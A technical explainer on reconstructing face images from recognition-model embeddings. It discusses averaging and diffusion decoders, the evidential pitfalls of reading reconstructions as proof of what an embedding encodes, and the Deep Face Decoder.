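# Reconstructing Images from Face Embeddings to See What a Recognition Model Encodes

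## Face embeddings and why they are turned back into pictures

A face recognition model is a neural network that converts a photograph of a face into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings of the same person should be close together and those of different people far apart, so that software can decide whether two photographs show the same person by comparing their embeddings. Ideally, an embedding records only who is in the photograph. Pose, lighting, background, glasses and expression can change while the person stays the same, so this non-identity information does not help recognition, and developers try to train the model to leave it out.

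The entries of an embedding have no labels, so it is hard to tell from the numbers how much information about the original photograph the embedding retains. One way to find out is to train a second network, called a decoder, to turn embeddings into images while the recognition model stays fixed. If the resulting picture, called the reconstruction, has the same turned head or glasses as the original photograph, the embedding probably held some trace of them. This isn't certain, because the decoder also learns how faces usually look and can draw a plausible feature that the embedding never specified.

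### From photograph to decision

*VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical system. A detector first finds the face and draws a box around it. The system then extends the box by a factor of 0.3 to take in the whole head, scales its shorter side to 256 pixels, and cuts out the central square of 224 by 224 pixels, which is all the recognition model receives. Hair and some background fall inside this crop, so they can in principle influence the embedding. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses smaller crops of 112 by 112 pixels and aligns them on five facial points, which removes much of the variation in position and tilt before the picture enters the network. Findings about what an embedding contains therefore depend partly on how the picture was cropped.

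The crop then passes through the backbone, the stack of layers that does most of the computation. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 16 layers, with 3-by-3 filters followed by large fully connected layers, and has about 138 million adjustable weights. ResNet-50 has 50 layers but only about 23 million weights. Its skip connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes such a deep network easier to train. A vision transformer divides the picture into square patches and, at every layer, computes how strongly each patch should draw on each of the others.

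The embedding is the output of a layer near the end of the network. Cao and colleagues use 2,048 numbers from ResNet-50, Deng and colleagues use 512, and Križaj, Plesh and colleagues use 4,096 from VGG-16 in *Deep Face Decoder*. Most systems then divide the vector by its length, so every embedding lies on a sphere of radius 1 and only its direction matters.

When a person enrols, the system stores a template: one embedding, or several combined. Cao and colleagues average the embeddings of several photographs and rescale the result to length 1. To check a new photograph, the system computes its embedding v and compares it with the template u by cosine similarity:

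cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, cos(u, v), is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If it exceeds a threshold, the system declares a match. Some systems use squared distance instead, which for vectors of length 1 equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v) and so ranks pairs identically. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) shows a set of face pairs with difficult changes of pose and lighting that a squared-distance threshold of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.45, classifies correctly.

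A looser threshold accepts more same-person pairs but also more different-person pairs, so measuring accuracy takes two numbers. The true accept rate is the share of same-person pairs accepted, and the false accept rate is the share of different-person pairs accepted. Researchers usually fix the false accept rate, find the threshold that produces it, and report the true accept rate at that threshold. Križaj and colleagues did this on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark of about 13,000 web photographs. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, their VGG-16 model accepted 79.2% of same-person pairs and their ResNet-50 model accepted 99.3%. The two models differ in training as well as in backbone, so the gap does not measure the effect of architecture alone. ISO/IEC (2021), the international standard for biometric testing, distinguishes false match rates for single comparisons from false accept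 rates for whole systems, but papers on embeddings often use "accept" for both.

### What training rewards

During training, the only label on each photograph is the person's identity. The labels don't include which pixels are background or which way the head is turned, so any insensitivity the model acquires to such details has to come from the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

The softmax loss, the oldest of the common choices, treats recognition as classification. A final layer holds one weight vector for each person in the training set, and a photograph's score for a person is the dot product of its embedding with that person's weight vector. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct person. The loss falls whenever the correct score rises relative to the others. This rewards discarding anything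 that causes confusion between people, but it does not directly require two photographs of one person to have similar embeddings. The loss can be low even if a man's embedding with a hat is some distance from his embedding without one, as long as both produce a high score for him. Deng and colleagues blame this for the weaker performance of softmax-trained models when pose or age varies widely.

Schroff and colleagues work on the embeddings themselves, with a triplet loss. Each training example consists of an anchor photograph a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of somebody else. Training aims for

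‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where f is the recognition model and α is a margin, set to 0.2. A triplet that already satisfies the inequality contributes nothing to the loss. Once a person's photographs are closer to each other than to anyone else's by the required margin, the pressure to bring them closer stops. Schroff and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the faces of one person can "live on a manifold" instead of collapsing to a point. But differences in pose or lighting can then survive as differences in position along that manifold.

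ArcFace, the loss that Deng and colleagues introduced, returns to classification and makes it stricter. It scales weight vectors and embeddings to fixed length, so that each score depends only on the angle θⱼ between the embedding and the weight vector of person j, which acts as a kind of centre for that person. It then adds a margin m to the angle for the correct person y:

L = −log [ exp(s cos(θᵧ + m)) / ( exp(s cos(θᵧ + m)) + Σⱼ≠ᵧ exp(s cos θⱼ) ) ]

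Deng and colleagues set the scale s to 64 and m to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The formula scores every photograph as if it were 29 degrees further from its own centre than it is, and the network can lower the loss only by moving the photograph closer to that centre.

ArcFace's margin brings each person's embeddings closer together, but they remain considerably spread out. On LFW, the average angle between an embedding and the centre of that person's embeddings was 28 degrees with ArcFace and 34 degrees with a comparable softmax loss without the margin. Deng and colleagues also found that differences in pose and age significantly widened the angles between embeddings of the same person.

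Cao and colleagues measured the effect of pose by comparing templates, each made from five photographs, for 300 people. For their ResNet-50 model, the average similarity between two templates of the same person was 0.69 when both were frontal and 0.62 when one was frontal and the other profile. Part of this drop could be because a profile view hides half the face. However, two profile templates, which both lack that half, averaged 0.65, higher than a frontal and a profile template. This suggests that the viewing angle itself, or something closely tied to it, affects the embedding.

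More recent models still show this spread. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) note that real models do not reach the theoretical extreme of mapping every photograph of a person to one point. For a ResNet-50 trained with ArcFace, they report an average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) of 0.290 between LFW photographs of the same person and 0.996 between photographs of different people. This separation is ample for recognition, but the variation among photographs of the same person leaves room for a good deal of non-identity information, and the distances alone do not show what that information is.

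### Why there is no exact inverse

Turning an embedding back into its photograph cannot work perfectly. A colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. An embedding of 2,048 numbers at the usual 32 bits each has 65,536 bits. There are far more possible crops than possible embeddings, so many crops must share an embedding. Most possible crops are noise, so this count alone does not prove that any two real photographs share one. But training also makes photographs of one person hard to tell apart by their embeddings, because it rewards the model for mapping them to nearly the same vector.

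Embeddings can be approximately inverted because they preserve similarity. Computers normally store passwords as hashes, scrambled codes that change completely when one character of the password changes. *ID2image* (Li, Smith and Huber, 2023) explains why stored face embeddings cannot be protected this way. Two photographs of a person never give exactly the same embedding, and hashing would turn that small difference into a large one, making comparison useless. A recognition system needs similar faces to have nearby vectors, and a decoder can learn from the same regularity.

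### Where the idea came from

The method began with general image recognition. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories of objects. Given the network's output Φ₀ for some photograph, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

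The first term measures how far the output for the current image x is from the target. The second penalises implausible pixel statistics, such as abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. Repeated reconstructions from the last layer gave visibly different pictures for which the network's output was practically the same. Reconstructions of a flamingo, for example, showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes.

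Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that a closer match in the network's output can come with a worse picture, which matters a great deal for faces. When they cut λ to a hundredth of its value, the average mismatch at the last layer fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the pictures barely resembled natural images any more.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a trained decoder. They ran a large set of photographs through a fixed network of the same type and trained a second network f to predict each photograph x from its features φ, minimising the average of ‖x − f(φ)‖² over the training set. The best prediction under this loss is the average of all natural images that could have produced those features, weighted by how likely each one is, so details that the features don't determine come out blurred. Training takes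 a lot of computation, but each reconstruction then takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with the 6 seconds reported for the earlier method.

On the same kind of network, optimisation produced sharper reconstructions than the trained decoder, but in the higher layers it lost the colours and positions of objects. The decoder's pictures were blurry but had roughly the right colours in roughly the right places, even from the final layer, so that information was still there. The methods probably differed because colour and position affected the features only weakly. An image with the wrong colours could then match the target features almost perfectly, whereas a decoder trained to reduce pixel error would learn to use even a faint signal.

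### Two reasons to reconstruct a face

For faces, these different methods serve different purposes. Much of the research on inverting face embeddings concerns security. An attacker who has obtained a template can use any image that the recognition system will accept as the enrolled person, whatever its pose or background. Someone who wants to interpret the recognition model needs the image closest to the original photograph, including details unrelated to identity.

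A reconstruction method that works well for an attacker can mislead someone studying what an embedding encodes. Li and colleagues searched a pretrained generator of realistic faces for images whose embeddings matched a target. The results showed the right person but often had the wrong pose, expression, lighting or background. Li and colleagues recovered several of these attributes from the same type of embedding by other means, so the errors in the pictures are not good evidence that the embedding had discarded them.

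Interpretation therefore calls for measures that compare the reconstruction with the original photograph, and three are common:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE) for 8-bit images, where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. The unit is the decibel, and higher is better.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1.
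- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between the internal activations. Lower is better.

Križaj and colleagues used PSNR to compare their decoder, built for interpretation, with published results from attack research. On six LFW photographs, the attack method's pictures averaged 10.2 decibels, and the decoder's reconstructions from VGG-16 embeddings averaged 16.8. These scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 79 and 37 on a scale from 0 to 255, so neither method closely reproduced the photographs. The comparison is loose because Križaj and colleagues took the competing pictures from the original papers, which may have inverted different recognition models. In a second set of six photographs, one version of their decoder scored almost 6 decibels lower than the competing method on one face.

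A decoder can also fail in the opposite way, achieving a good PSNR with a blurry, averaged face whose embedding differs from the target. Such a picture would be of little use to an attacker. In practice the difference may be small, since verification accuracy declined only slightly when Križaj and colleagues replaced one photograph in each LFW pair with its reconstruction.

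## What a decoder draws when information is missing

A decoder has to fill in every pixel, even where the embedding lacks the information to determine it. What it draws there depends mainly on how it was trained. A decoder trained to minimise squared error produces an average of the photographs consistent with the embedding, so the missing details appear blurred. A diffusion decoder, which builds a picture by removing noise in many small steps, produces one of those photographs at random, so the missing details are sharp but invented.

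### Averages from squared error

Let e be the embedding of a photograph x, and let p(x | e) describe how likely each photograph that fits this embedding is to be the original. If the decoder outputs a picture g, its expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[‖x − g‖² | e] = E[‖x − m‖² | e] + ‖m − g‖², where m = E[x | e]

Here m is the conditional mean, the weighted average that Dosovitskiy and Brox call the "expected pre-image". The first part is the spread of those photographs around m and does not depend on g. The second part is zero only when g equals m, so with enough capacity and training data the decoder tends towards m.

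A background pixel might be white (1) in half of all photographs and black (0) in the other half. If the embedding carries no information about this pixel, the decoder draws 0.5, a mid-grey, and the squared error is always 0.25. If the embedding indicates the colour with 80% certainty, the decoder draws 0.8 when white is more likely and 0.2 when black is more likely. It is off by 0.2 four times in five and by 0.8 otherwise, so the mean squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. That is 36% lower than 0.25, so the embedding explains 36% of the pixel's variance. PSNR rises by only 1.9 decibels, although the guess is right four times in five.

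Whole shapes average in the same way. If an embedding fits a head turned left and a head turned right equally well, the conditional mean is the two images overlaid. If the embedding fits a range of poses centred on the camera, the mean is a blurred face looking straight ahead. A frontal reconstruction from a frontal photograph is therefore weak evidence that the embedding encodes pose.

### Samples from a diffusion decoder

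Kansy, Raël and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion*, show how the same set-up leads to a decoder that samples. They begin with the squared-error loss for a decoder g, with the recognition model frozen:

J = ‖x − g(e)‖²

This loss needs only pairs of photographs and embeddings, so it works in the black-box setting, without access to the inside of the recognition model. Next they add random noise ε, with standard deviation σ, to the photograph, which gives x̃ = x + ε. Adding and subtracting x̃ inside the loss does not change its value:

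J = ‖(x̃ − x) − (x̃ − g(e))‖² = ‖ε − (x̃ − g(e))‖²

The term x̃ − g(e) now predicts the noise. Kansy and colleagues replace it with a network ε_θ(x̃, e, t), where t indicates the noise level, which gives the usual training loss of a conditional diffusion model. Unlike the decoder g, which received only the embedding, the new network also receives the noisy photograph.

The argument about squared error still applies, so the best estimate of the photograph is now E[x | x̃, e], the average of the photographs that fit both the embedding and the noisy picture. A statistical result called Tweedie's formula relates this average to a gradient:

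E[x | x̃, e] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p(x̃ | e)

The gradient ∇ log p(x̃ | e), called the conditional score, gives the direction in which to shift the noisy picture's pixels to make it more probable for this embedding. Subtracting the predicted noise from x̃ also gives an estimate of the photograph, so the prediction must approximate −σ² times the score. Kansy and colleagues argue this step informally, but Batzolis and colleagues (2021) had already proved in *Conditional Image Generation with Score-Based Diffusion Models* that minimising a loss of this kind yields the conditional score.

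The decoder makes a picture by starting from pure noise and following the score in small steps as the noise level falls. If the network is perfectly trained, the picture is a random draw from p(x | e). The starting noise determines whatever the embedding doesn't specify, so different starting noise gives different pictures.

The background pixel shows why these pictures are sharp. Suppose the embedding implies an 80% chance that the pixel is white. While the noise is very strong, the noisy picture is uninformative, so the network's estimate is 0.8, the same light grey as before. Once σ has fallen to 0.2, a noisy value of 0.7 gives an estimate above 0.99, and a noisy value of 0.3 gives about 0.03. The pixel ends up white in 80% of runs and black in 20%, and is never grey.

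Sampling makes the picture less accurate on average. The sampled pixel differs from the original with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This is also its mean squared error, which is twice the averaging decoder's 0.16. *PRISM* (2026) shows that exact sampling doubles the error in general, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, showed that some increase in error is usually unavoidable because the estimate with the lowest error generally does not have the statistics of real images. Here that estimate is grey, while the real pixels are always black or white. A sampling decoder with 80% certainty has a larger error (0.32) than a decoder with no information that always draws grey (0.25), so PSNR is a poor way to compare a decoder that samples with one that averages.

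Bayes' theorem separates the contribution of the embedding from that of the image prior, the decoder's learned expectations about faces:

∇ log p(x | e) = ∇ log p(e | x) + ∇ log p(x)

The first term on the right pulls the picture towards a match with the embedding, and the second pulls it towards an ordinary face photograph. As Kansy and colleagues point out, a pixel search follows only the first term unless a penalty replaces the second. This helps explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures became less natural when they weakened their penalty. If a property has no effect on the embedding, the prior alone determines how the decoder draws it. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which an encoder maps every image to the same value. The decoder then becomes an ordinary image generator, and its pictures can look just as realistic as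 before.

Many diffusion decoders also depart from p(x | e) by design. With guidance, the decoder predicts the noise once with the embedding and once without it, then multiplies the difference by a factor s. Setting s = 1 leaves the prediction with the embedding unchanged. Kansy and colleagues use s = 2 by default, which reduced their measure of how much expression varies among pictures generated from one embedding, from 1.35 to 1.10. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) describes the general tradeoff, in which closer agreement with the input moves the samples away from the true conditional distribution. Guided pictures can therefore resemble one another more than the embedding justifies.

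### The right hair for the wrong reason

A reconstruction can also be correct about a property that the embedding does not record. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of photographs of women and men, long hair appears in 80% of the women's photographs and 10% of the men's, and the embedding records only the person's sex. A decoder that draws the more likely hair length gives every woman long hair and every man short hair. It is right for 80% of the women and 90% of the men, or 85% overall. Always drawing short hair would be right only 55% of the time, since 45% of the photographs show long hair.

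The result looks even more convincing when measured by variance. A squared-error decoder would explain 49% of the variance in hair length, compared with 36% of the variance in the background pixel, which the embedding did partly record. A sampling decoder would draw the right hair length 75% of the time, while random draws that ignored the embedding would be right about 50% of the time.

This embedding contains statistical information about hair length because sex predicts hair length, but it stays the same if a woman cuts her hair. Researchers studying a recognition model usually want to know whether the hair itself affects the embedding, and they can't tell from the overall agreement between photographs and reconstructions. They can learn more from the mistakes, since a decoder that draws the more likely length gives long hair to every short-haired woman.

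*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) suggests weighing such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the information is present divided by its probability if the information is absent. Suppose an embedding that recorded hair would always lead to the right length, and that without this information a sampling decoder would draw long hair for 80% of women. Drawing a long-haired woman with long hair then gives a ratio of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, which barely changes the odds. Drawing a short-haired woman with short hair gives 1 / 0.2 = 5, so people who are unusual for their group are much better test cases than typical ones.

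The realism of a reconstruction is even weaker evidence that the information was present. Kamitani and Shirakawa give an example from brain imaging, where researchers try to reconstruct what a person saw from recorded brain activity. If realistic pictures appear 95% of the time when the information is present and 90% of the time when it is absent, they are only 1.06 times as likely when it is present. If the test is instead to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, a ratio of 90. However, the candidates have to be hard to tell apart by other means. To test whether a face embedding records pose, for example, they should all show the same person, because otherwise identity alone could be enough to pick out the true image.

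### Two kinds of error

A reconstruction may omit something the embedding encodes, or show something the embedding does not encode. Shu (2026) explains in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that this happens because a learned decoder's output depends on the decoder's architecture and training data as well as on the representation.

Omissions often come from a weak decoder. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages, which contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans but are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them. They define information relative to what a limited predictor can extract, and the share of variance explained is a special case. The 36% for the background pixel therefore depends on both the embedding and the decoder. The decoder's output format can also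 cause omissions. Kansy and colleagues' main network produces images of 64 by 64 pixels, which are too coarse to show a mole, so the absence of a mole is not evidence about what the embedding contains.

A decoder trained mostly on one kind of face may also draw other faces badly, even when their embeddings are informative. Kansy and colleagues found poorer likenesses for some groups that were rare in the data, which they attribute to biases in both the recognition model and the decoder's training photographs. We can't tell from the reconstruction alone which network lost the information.

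This complicates the use of reconstruction to compare image encoders, networks that turn pictures into features for other software. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared SigLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, with SigLIP2, whose training added captioning, self-distillation and predicting masked parts of images. They kept each encoder frozen and trained decoders with squared error on 115,000 photographs. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four resolutions tested, and they treat reconstruction quality as a direct measure of how much information the features preserve.

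Strictly, the comparison between encoders measures how much the decoder could recover. Using the same decoder design for both encoders makes it much fairer, though one encoder's features might still suit that design better. Allakhverdov and colleagues scored reconstructions by their similarity to the originals in the feature space of either SigLIP2 or CLIP, another encoder of pictures and text. Scoring with SigLIP2 could favour reconstructions made from its own features. These encoders also output far more numbers than a face recognition model does. The smallest SigLIP feature grid in the study has 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 values, as many as a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

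*Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) also keeps the decoder design and training fixed while changing the embedding model, but its decoders answer questions about the picture instead of drawing it. This avoids judging an embedding by pixel accuracy, though the result still depends on what the decoder can extract.

The decoder adds details from its image prior and from correlations such as the one between sex and hair. Brain imaging has a similar problem. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa and colleagues (2024) found that methods based on generative AI produced realistic pictures but generalised poorly. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, reports that as the brain signal weakens, the output approaches a typical picture of whatever category the system has inferred. For faces, the equivalent would be a typical person of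 the inferred age and sex. Similarly, when Kansy and colleagues shifted embeddings towards greater age, glasses appeared in the pictures, which they attributed to the decoder's training photographs.

A second decoder offers some protection. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for editing face templates, visualises them with both a regression decoder and a separately trained diffusion decoder, on the grounds that an effect seen in both is less likely to come from either one. But two decoders trained on similar photographs can learn the same correlations, so both could give long hair to every woman.

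### Changing one property of the photograph

The most direct test uses two photographs of the same person that differ in one property. If the reconstructions differ in that property too, the two embeddings must differ, because the decoder received nothing else from the photographs. A sampling decoder must use the same starting noise for both photographs, or draw several samples for each, to rule out differences due to chance. In the hair example, the woman's reconstruction would show the same hair after her haircut, so it would no longer match her photograph.

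Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, ran this test on general image encoders trained by self-supervision, in which a network learns without labels by giving similar outputs to altered versions of the same picture. They altered a test photograph in several ways, computed the 2,048-number representation of each version and drew three samples from each representation with a diffusion decoder. The samples reflected changes in the size of the object, the colours of the background and whether the picture was in colour or greyscale, so the representations still contained this information even though the networks had been trained to ignore such changes. The samples did not reflect vertical shifts.

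A changed reconstruction is stronger evidence than an unchanged one, because the decoder may not reproduce a small difference between the embeddings. Measuring the distance between the embeddings directly can reveal such a difference. It is also hard to change only one thing between two photos. A person who takes off their glasses may also move their head or be lit differently, and editing software can leave traces that affect the recognition model.

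### Many pictures from one embedding

A second test keeps the embedding fixed and varies the decoder's random input. Mahendran and Vedaldi's repeated pixel searches were an early version. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) attributes the differences between the resulting images partly to details that the network ignores.

Bordes and colleagues turned this into a rule for diffusion decoders that the representation contains what all the samples share, but not what varies greatly between them. They applied the rule to two stages of the same networks. The backbone produces the representation that other software normally uses. During training, a small extra network called the projector transforms this representation, and the training loss applies only to the projector's output. Samples from the backbone representation kept even the pose and size of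 an animal, while samples from the projector output varied much more. The network therefore discarded most of this detail in the projector. Results for a face recognition model may also depend on which layer supplies the vector.

Bordes and colleagues also checked that their samples matched the input. They computed each sample's representation and ranked 50,000 validation images by closeness to it. For Dino, one of the self-supervised networks, the image that supplied the original representation had an average rank of 1.00, which is essentially perfect, compared with 5.65 for a network trained with labels. Variation among the label-trained network's samples is harder to interpret, since some of it may come from samples that do not quite fit the representation. Bordes and colleagues did not use classifier guidance, which removes one possible source of artificial agreement.

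The rule is too simple when information is partial. A background that is white in 80% of samples is neither constant nor freely varying, and the 80% has to be compared with the rate in ordinary photographs. If half of those have white backgrounds, the embedding has made one more likely, but if 80% do, it may have contributed nothing. The rule also fails when features are correlated. In the hair example, 80% of the samples from any woman's embedding would have long hair, compared with 45% of photographs in general.

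Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, used a different kind of sampler and applied it to a face recognition model. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a code and then restores it. This code, c, holds nearly everything visible in the picture. They then trained an invertible network t, which runs equally well in both directions, to convert c into a vector v with the help of the recognition model's representation z. Up to a constant, training minimises

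½‖t(c | z)‖² − log |det ∇t(c | z)|

The first term keeps v = t(c | z) small, and the second stops the network from shrinking every code to zero. Together they make v follow a standard normal distribution whatever z is, so v holds the information in c that z leaves out. To sample, Rombach and colleagues keep z, draw a random v, run t backwards to get a new code, and decode it into a picture.

On AlexNet, an object classifier, they used FID to compare this sampler with a decoder that gives a single answer. FID measures how much the statistics of a set of pictures differ from those of real photographs (lower is better). At the last convolutional layer, the sampler scored 23.6 and the single-answer decoder 25.2. At the network's final output, where much more information is missing, the sampler scored 27.4 and the single-answer decoder 352.6. The sampler's pictures still looked natural because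 it could fill the gaps at random.

Rombach and colleagues drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers of FaceNet, the recognition model introduced by Schroff and colleagues. The variation among samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, so most of the information loss happened in the deepest layers. Pose varied more with depth, as one would hope in a recognition model, but glasses remained visible in the average of the samples at every layer.

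By itself, the result for glasses could be another case of correlation, for example with age. Rombach and colleagues also ran a version of the first test, using a second invertible network to separate the code into factors such as hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smile. They replaced one factor at a time with the same factor from another person's photograph and measured how far FaceNet's embedding moved. The embedding was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. Correlation in the sampler cannot explain this, because the measurement uses FaceNet's own embeddings of the original and edited pictures. However, the editing network may have changed other features along with the glasses. Rombach and colleagues suggest that FaceNet fails to recognise people who put on glasses, but an average distance does not show how often the change would be large enough to prevent a match.

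### Decoding random vectors

The third test gives the decoder a vector unrelated to the photograph. Any feature that still appears must come from the decoder. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) did this with randomly transformed embeddings in *Unmasking Face Embeddings* and got nearly the same generic face each time. The test also provides a baseline for scores. *BrainBits* (2024), a study of reconstruction from brain recordings, found that a random baseline built from the generator alone scored far higher than most people would expect.

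The baseline has to go through the same procedure as the real result. *Seeing Without Seeing* reports that researchers obtained convincing pictures even from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best output. Anyone who shows the best of 20 reconstructions should therefore compare it with the best of 20 from random vectors.

Random numbers may also look nothing like real embeddings, in which case the test shows only how the decoder handles unfamiliar input. A better control is often to swap embeddings, so that each person's reconstruction comes from somebody else's. In the hair example, a decoder that draws the more common hair length for the sex indicated by the embedding would be right 50% of the time with swapped embeddings and 85% with the correct ones. This gap comes entirely from sex, so it isn't evidence that the embedding records hair length. When embeddings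 are swapped only between people of the same sex, the decoder is still right 85% of the time, so the correct embedding adds nothing about hair length beyond the person's sex.

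## Decoders trained to reproduce the original photograph

A reconstruction can show whether an embedding encodes pose only if the decoder can draw faces in different poses and its training favours the pose of the original photograph. Two early methods for inverting face embeddings did not meet these conditions because they fixed the pose in advance. The Deep Face Decoder, which Križaj and colleagues built to study what embeddings contain, meets both. It recovers more of the original pose and background from VGG-16 embeddings than from ResNet-50 embeddings, but the two recognition models differ in so many ways that the cause is hard to identify.

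### Methods that fixed the pose in advance

Zhmoginov and Sandler (2016), in *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks*, worked with a version of FaceNet that turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into an embedding of 128 numbers. Like Mahendran and Vedaldi, they adjusted the pixels of an image p step by step until its embedding F(p) came close to a target e. Many images have nearly the right embedding, and most of them are noise or jumbles of face fragments. Zhmoginov and Sandler therefore added a guiding image p_G, a picture of another face, and minimised

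‖F(p) − e‖² + w_G ‖a(p) − a(p_G)‖ + w_TV R(p)

where a gives the activations of an intermediate FaceNet layer, R penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and w_G and w_TV are weights. The target embedding supplies the person, while the guiding image supplies the pose, expression and background. With w_G too low, the result broke up into fragments, and with w_G too high, it was almost indistinguishable from the guiding image. If the guiding image showed someone of a different gender or nationality, the result sometimes resembled that face, with only a few features taken from the embedding.

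Zhmoginov and Sandler also used the same loss to train a decoder that produces a picture in a single pass. The embeddings of the pictures from their best version had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to the target embeddings. Different real photographs of one person average about 0.6, so by FaceNet's measure the decoder's pictures were closer to the original photograph than another photograph of the same person would usually be. But they all had the pose of the guiding image, because the loss penalises any departure from that image and compares only embeddings, not the picture and the original photograph. Even if the target embedding recorded that the head was turned, the picture could not show it.

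Cole, Belanger and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features*, trained on photographs, but only ones with almost the same pose. They wanted to turn any photograph into an evenly lit, forward-facing portrait with a neutral expression. They started with 2.6 million photographs and removed those that were blurry or monochrome, or that showed strong expressions, eyeglasses, or heads turned or tilted by more than 5 degrees, which left about 12,000. They then averaged the photographs of each person to get about 1,000 faces, and blended each face with similar-looking ones to make a million training images.

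Their decoder starts from 1,024 numbers taken from a FaceNet layer below the final embedding. One branch predicts the positions of landmarks such as the tip of the nose, and another draws the face in a standard layout. A warping step then moves the drawing to fit the landmarks. The loss adds the errors in the landmarks and the drawing to a penalty for differences between FaceNet's embeddings of the input and output. This penalty raised the share of LFW portraits that FaceNet matched to the person in the input from about 98% to 100%.

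The decoder produced stable portraits even from photographs with turned heads, sunglasses or hats. Cole and colleagues attribute this to FaceNet's invariance to such changes, but they had already assumed this invariance when they chose the training images. A decoder trained to draw only frontal faces cannot show that a head was turned. If the embedding did change with the angle of the head, the decoder would draw a slightly different frontal face. The stable portraits therefore support only the narrower conclusion that turning the head did not disturb the identity information enough to spoil the likeness.

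### How the Deep Face Decoder works

Križaj and colleagues published the Deep Face Decoder in 2024. They freeze the recognition model and train a decoder D to bring its reconstruction x̂ = D(e) close to x, the photograph that produced the embedding e. The photographs vary in pose, lighting and surroundings, so the decoder can lower its loss by using any information about them that the embedding contains.

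The decoder is an inverted VGG network. A VGG recognition network reduces a picture to a vector in stages, and the decoder expands a vector in stages into a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Križaj and colleagues chose this design because it had produced better pictures than ResNet-based designs in earlier work on other decoding tasks. Four dropout layers reduce overfitting by each switching off a random half of their inputs at every training step.

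The loss measures three kinds of difference between the photograph and the reconstruction:

L_pix = ‖x − x̂‖²

L_grad = ‖∇x − ∇x̂‖²

L_perc = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖²

The pixel loss, L_pix, is the squared error. The gradient loss, L_grad, compares the differences between neighbouring pixels, written ∇x, which are large at edges. The perceptual loss, L_perc, passes both pictures through another network, the perceptual network, and compares the activations φ in one of its intermediate layers. Križaj and colleagues used face recognition networks as perceptual networks.

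The pixel loss favours the conditional mean m, the average of the photographs that fit the embedding. Križaj and colleagues added the gradient loss because pixel losses alone tend to make pictures too smooth. However, taking differences between neighbouring pixels is linear, so the best gradients under a squared error are those of the same average picture, ∇m. A perfect decoder would therefore gain no sharpness from the gradient loss. The loss can still make the picture from a real decoder with limited capacity clearer, because it penalises errors at edges more than gradual errors in brightness.

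The perceptual loss works differently because φ is not linear. Suppose the background next to a cheek is darker than the skin in half of the photographs that fit an embedding, and lighter by the same amount in the other half. The average of these photographs has no visible edge there, but a feature that measures only the strength of the edge, regardless of which side is darker, has the same value in all of them. The perceptual loss is therefore lower when the decoder draws an edge, even though the embedding does not determine which side should be darker. This can add detail that the embedding does not specify, although the pixel loss limits how much.

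Križaj and colleagues apply all three losses to the whole picture and again to a crop of the central face, with a weight of 1 on each of the six terms. Errors inside the crop therefore count twice. If the decoder lacks the capacity to reproduce everything, it will tend to do better on the face, so a blurred background may partly result from the extra weight on the face.

Križaj and colleagues deliberately left out an adversarial loss, a common way to make generated pictures look real. With this loss, a second network learns to distinguish the decoder's pictures from photographs, and the decoder learns to produce pictures that the second network mistakes for photographs. A blurred background would make a generated picture easier to detect, so the decoder has to draw a sharp one even if the embedding contains no information about it. The researchers accepted less realistic pictures to avoid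 such distortions.

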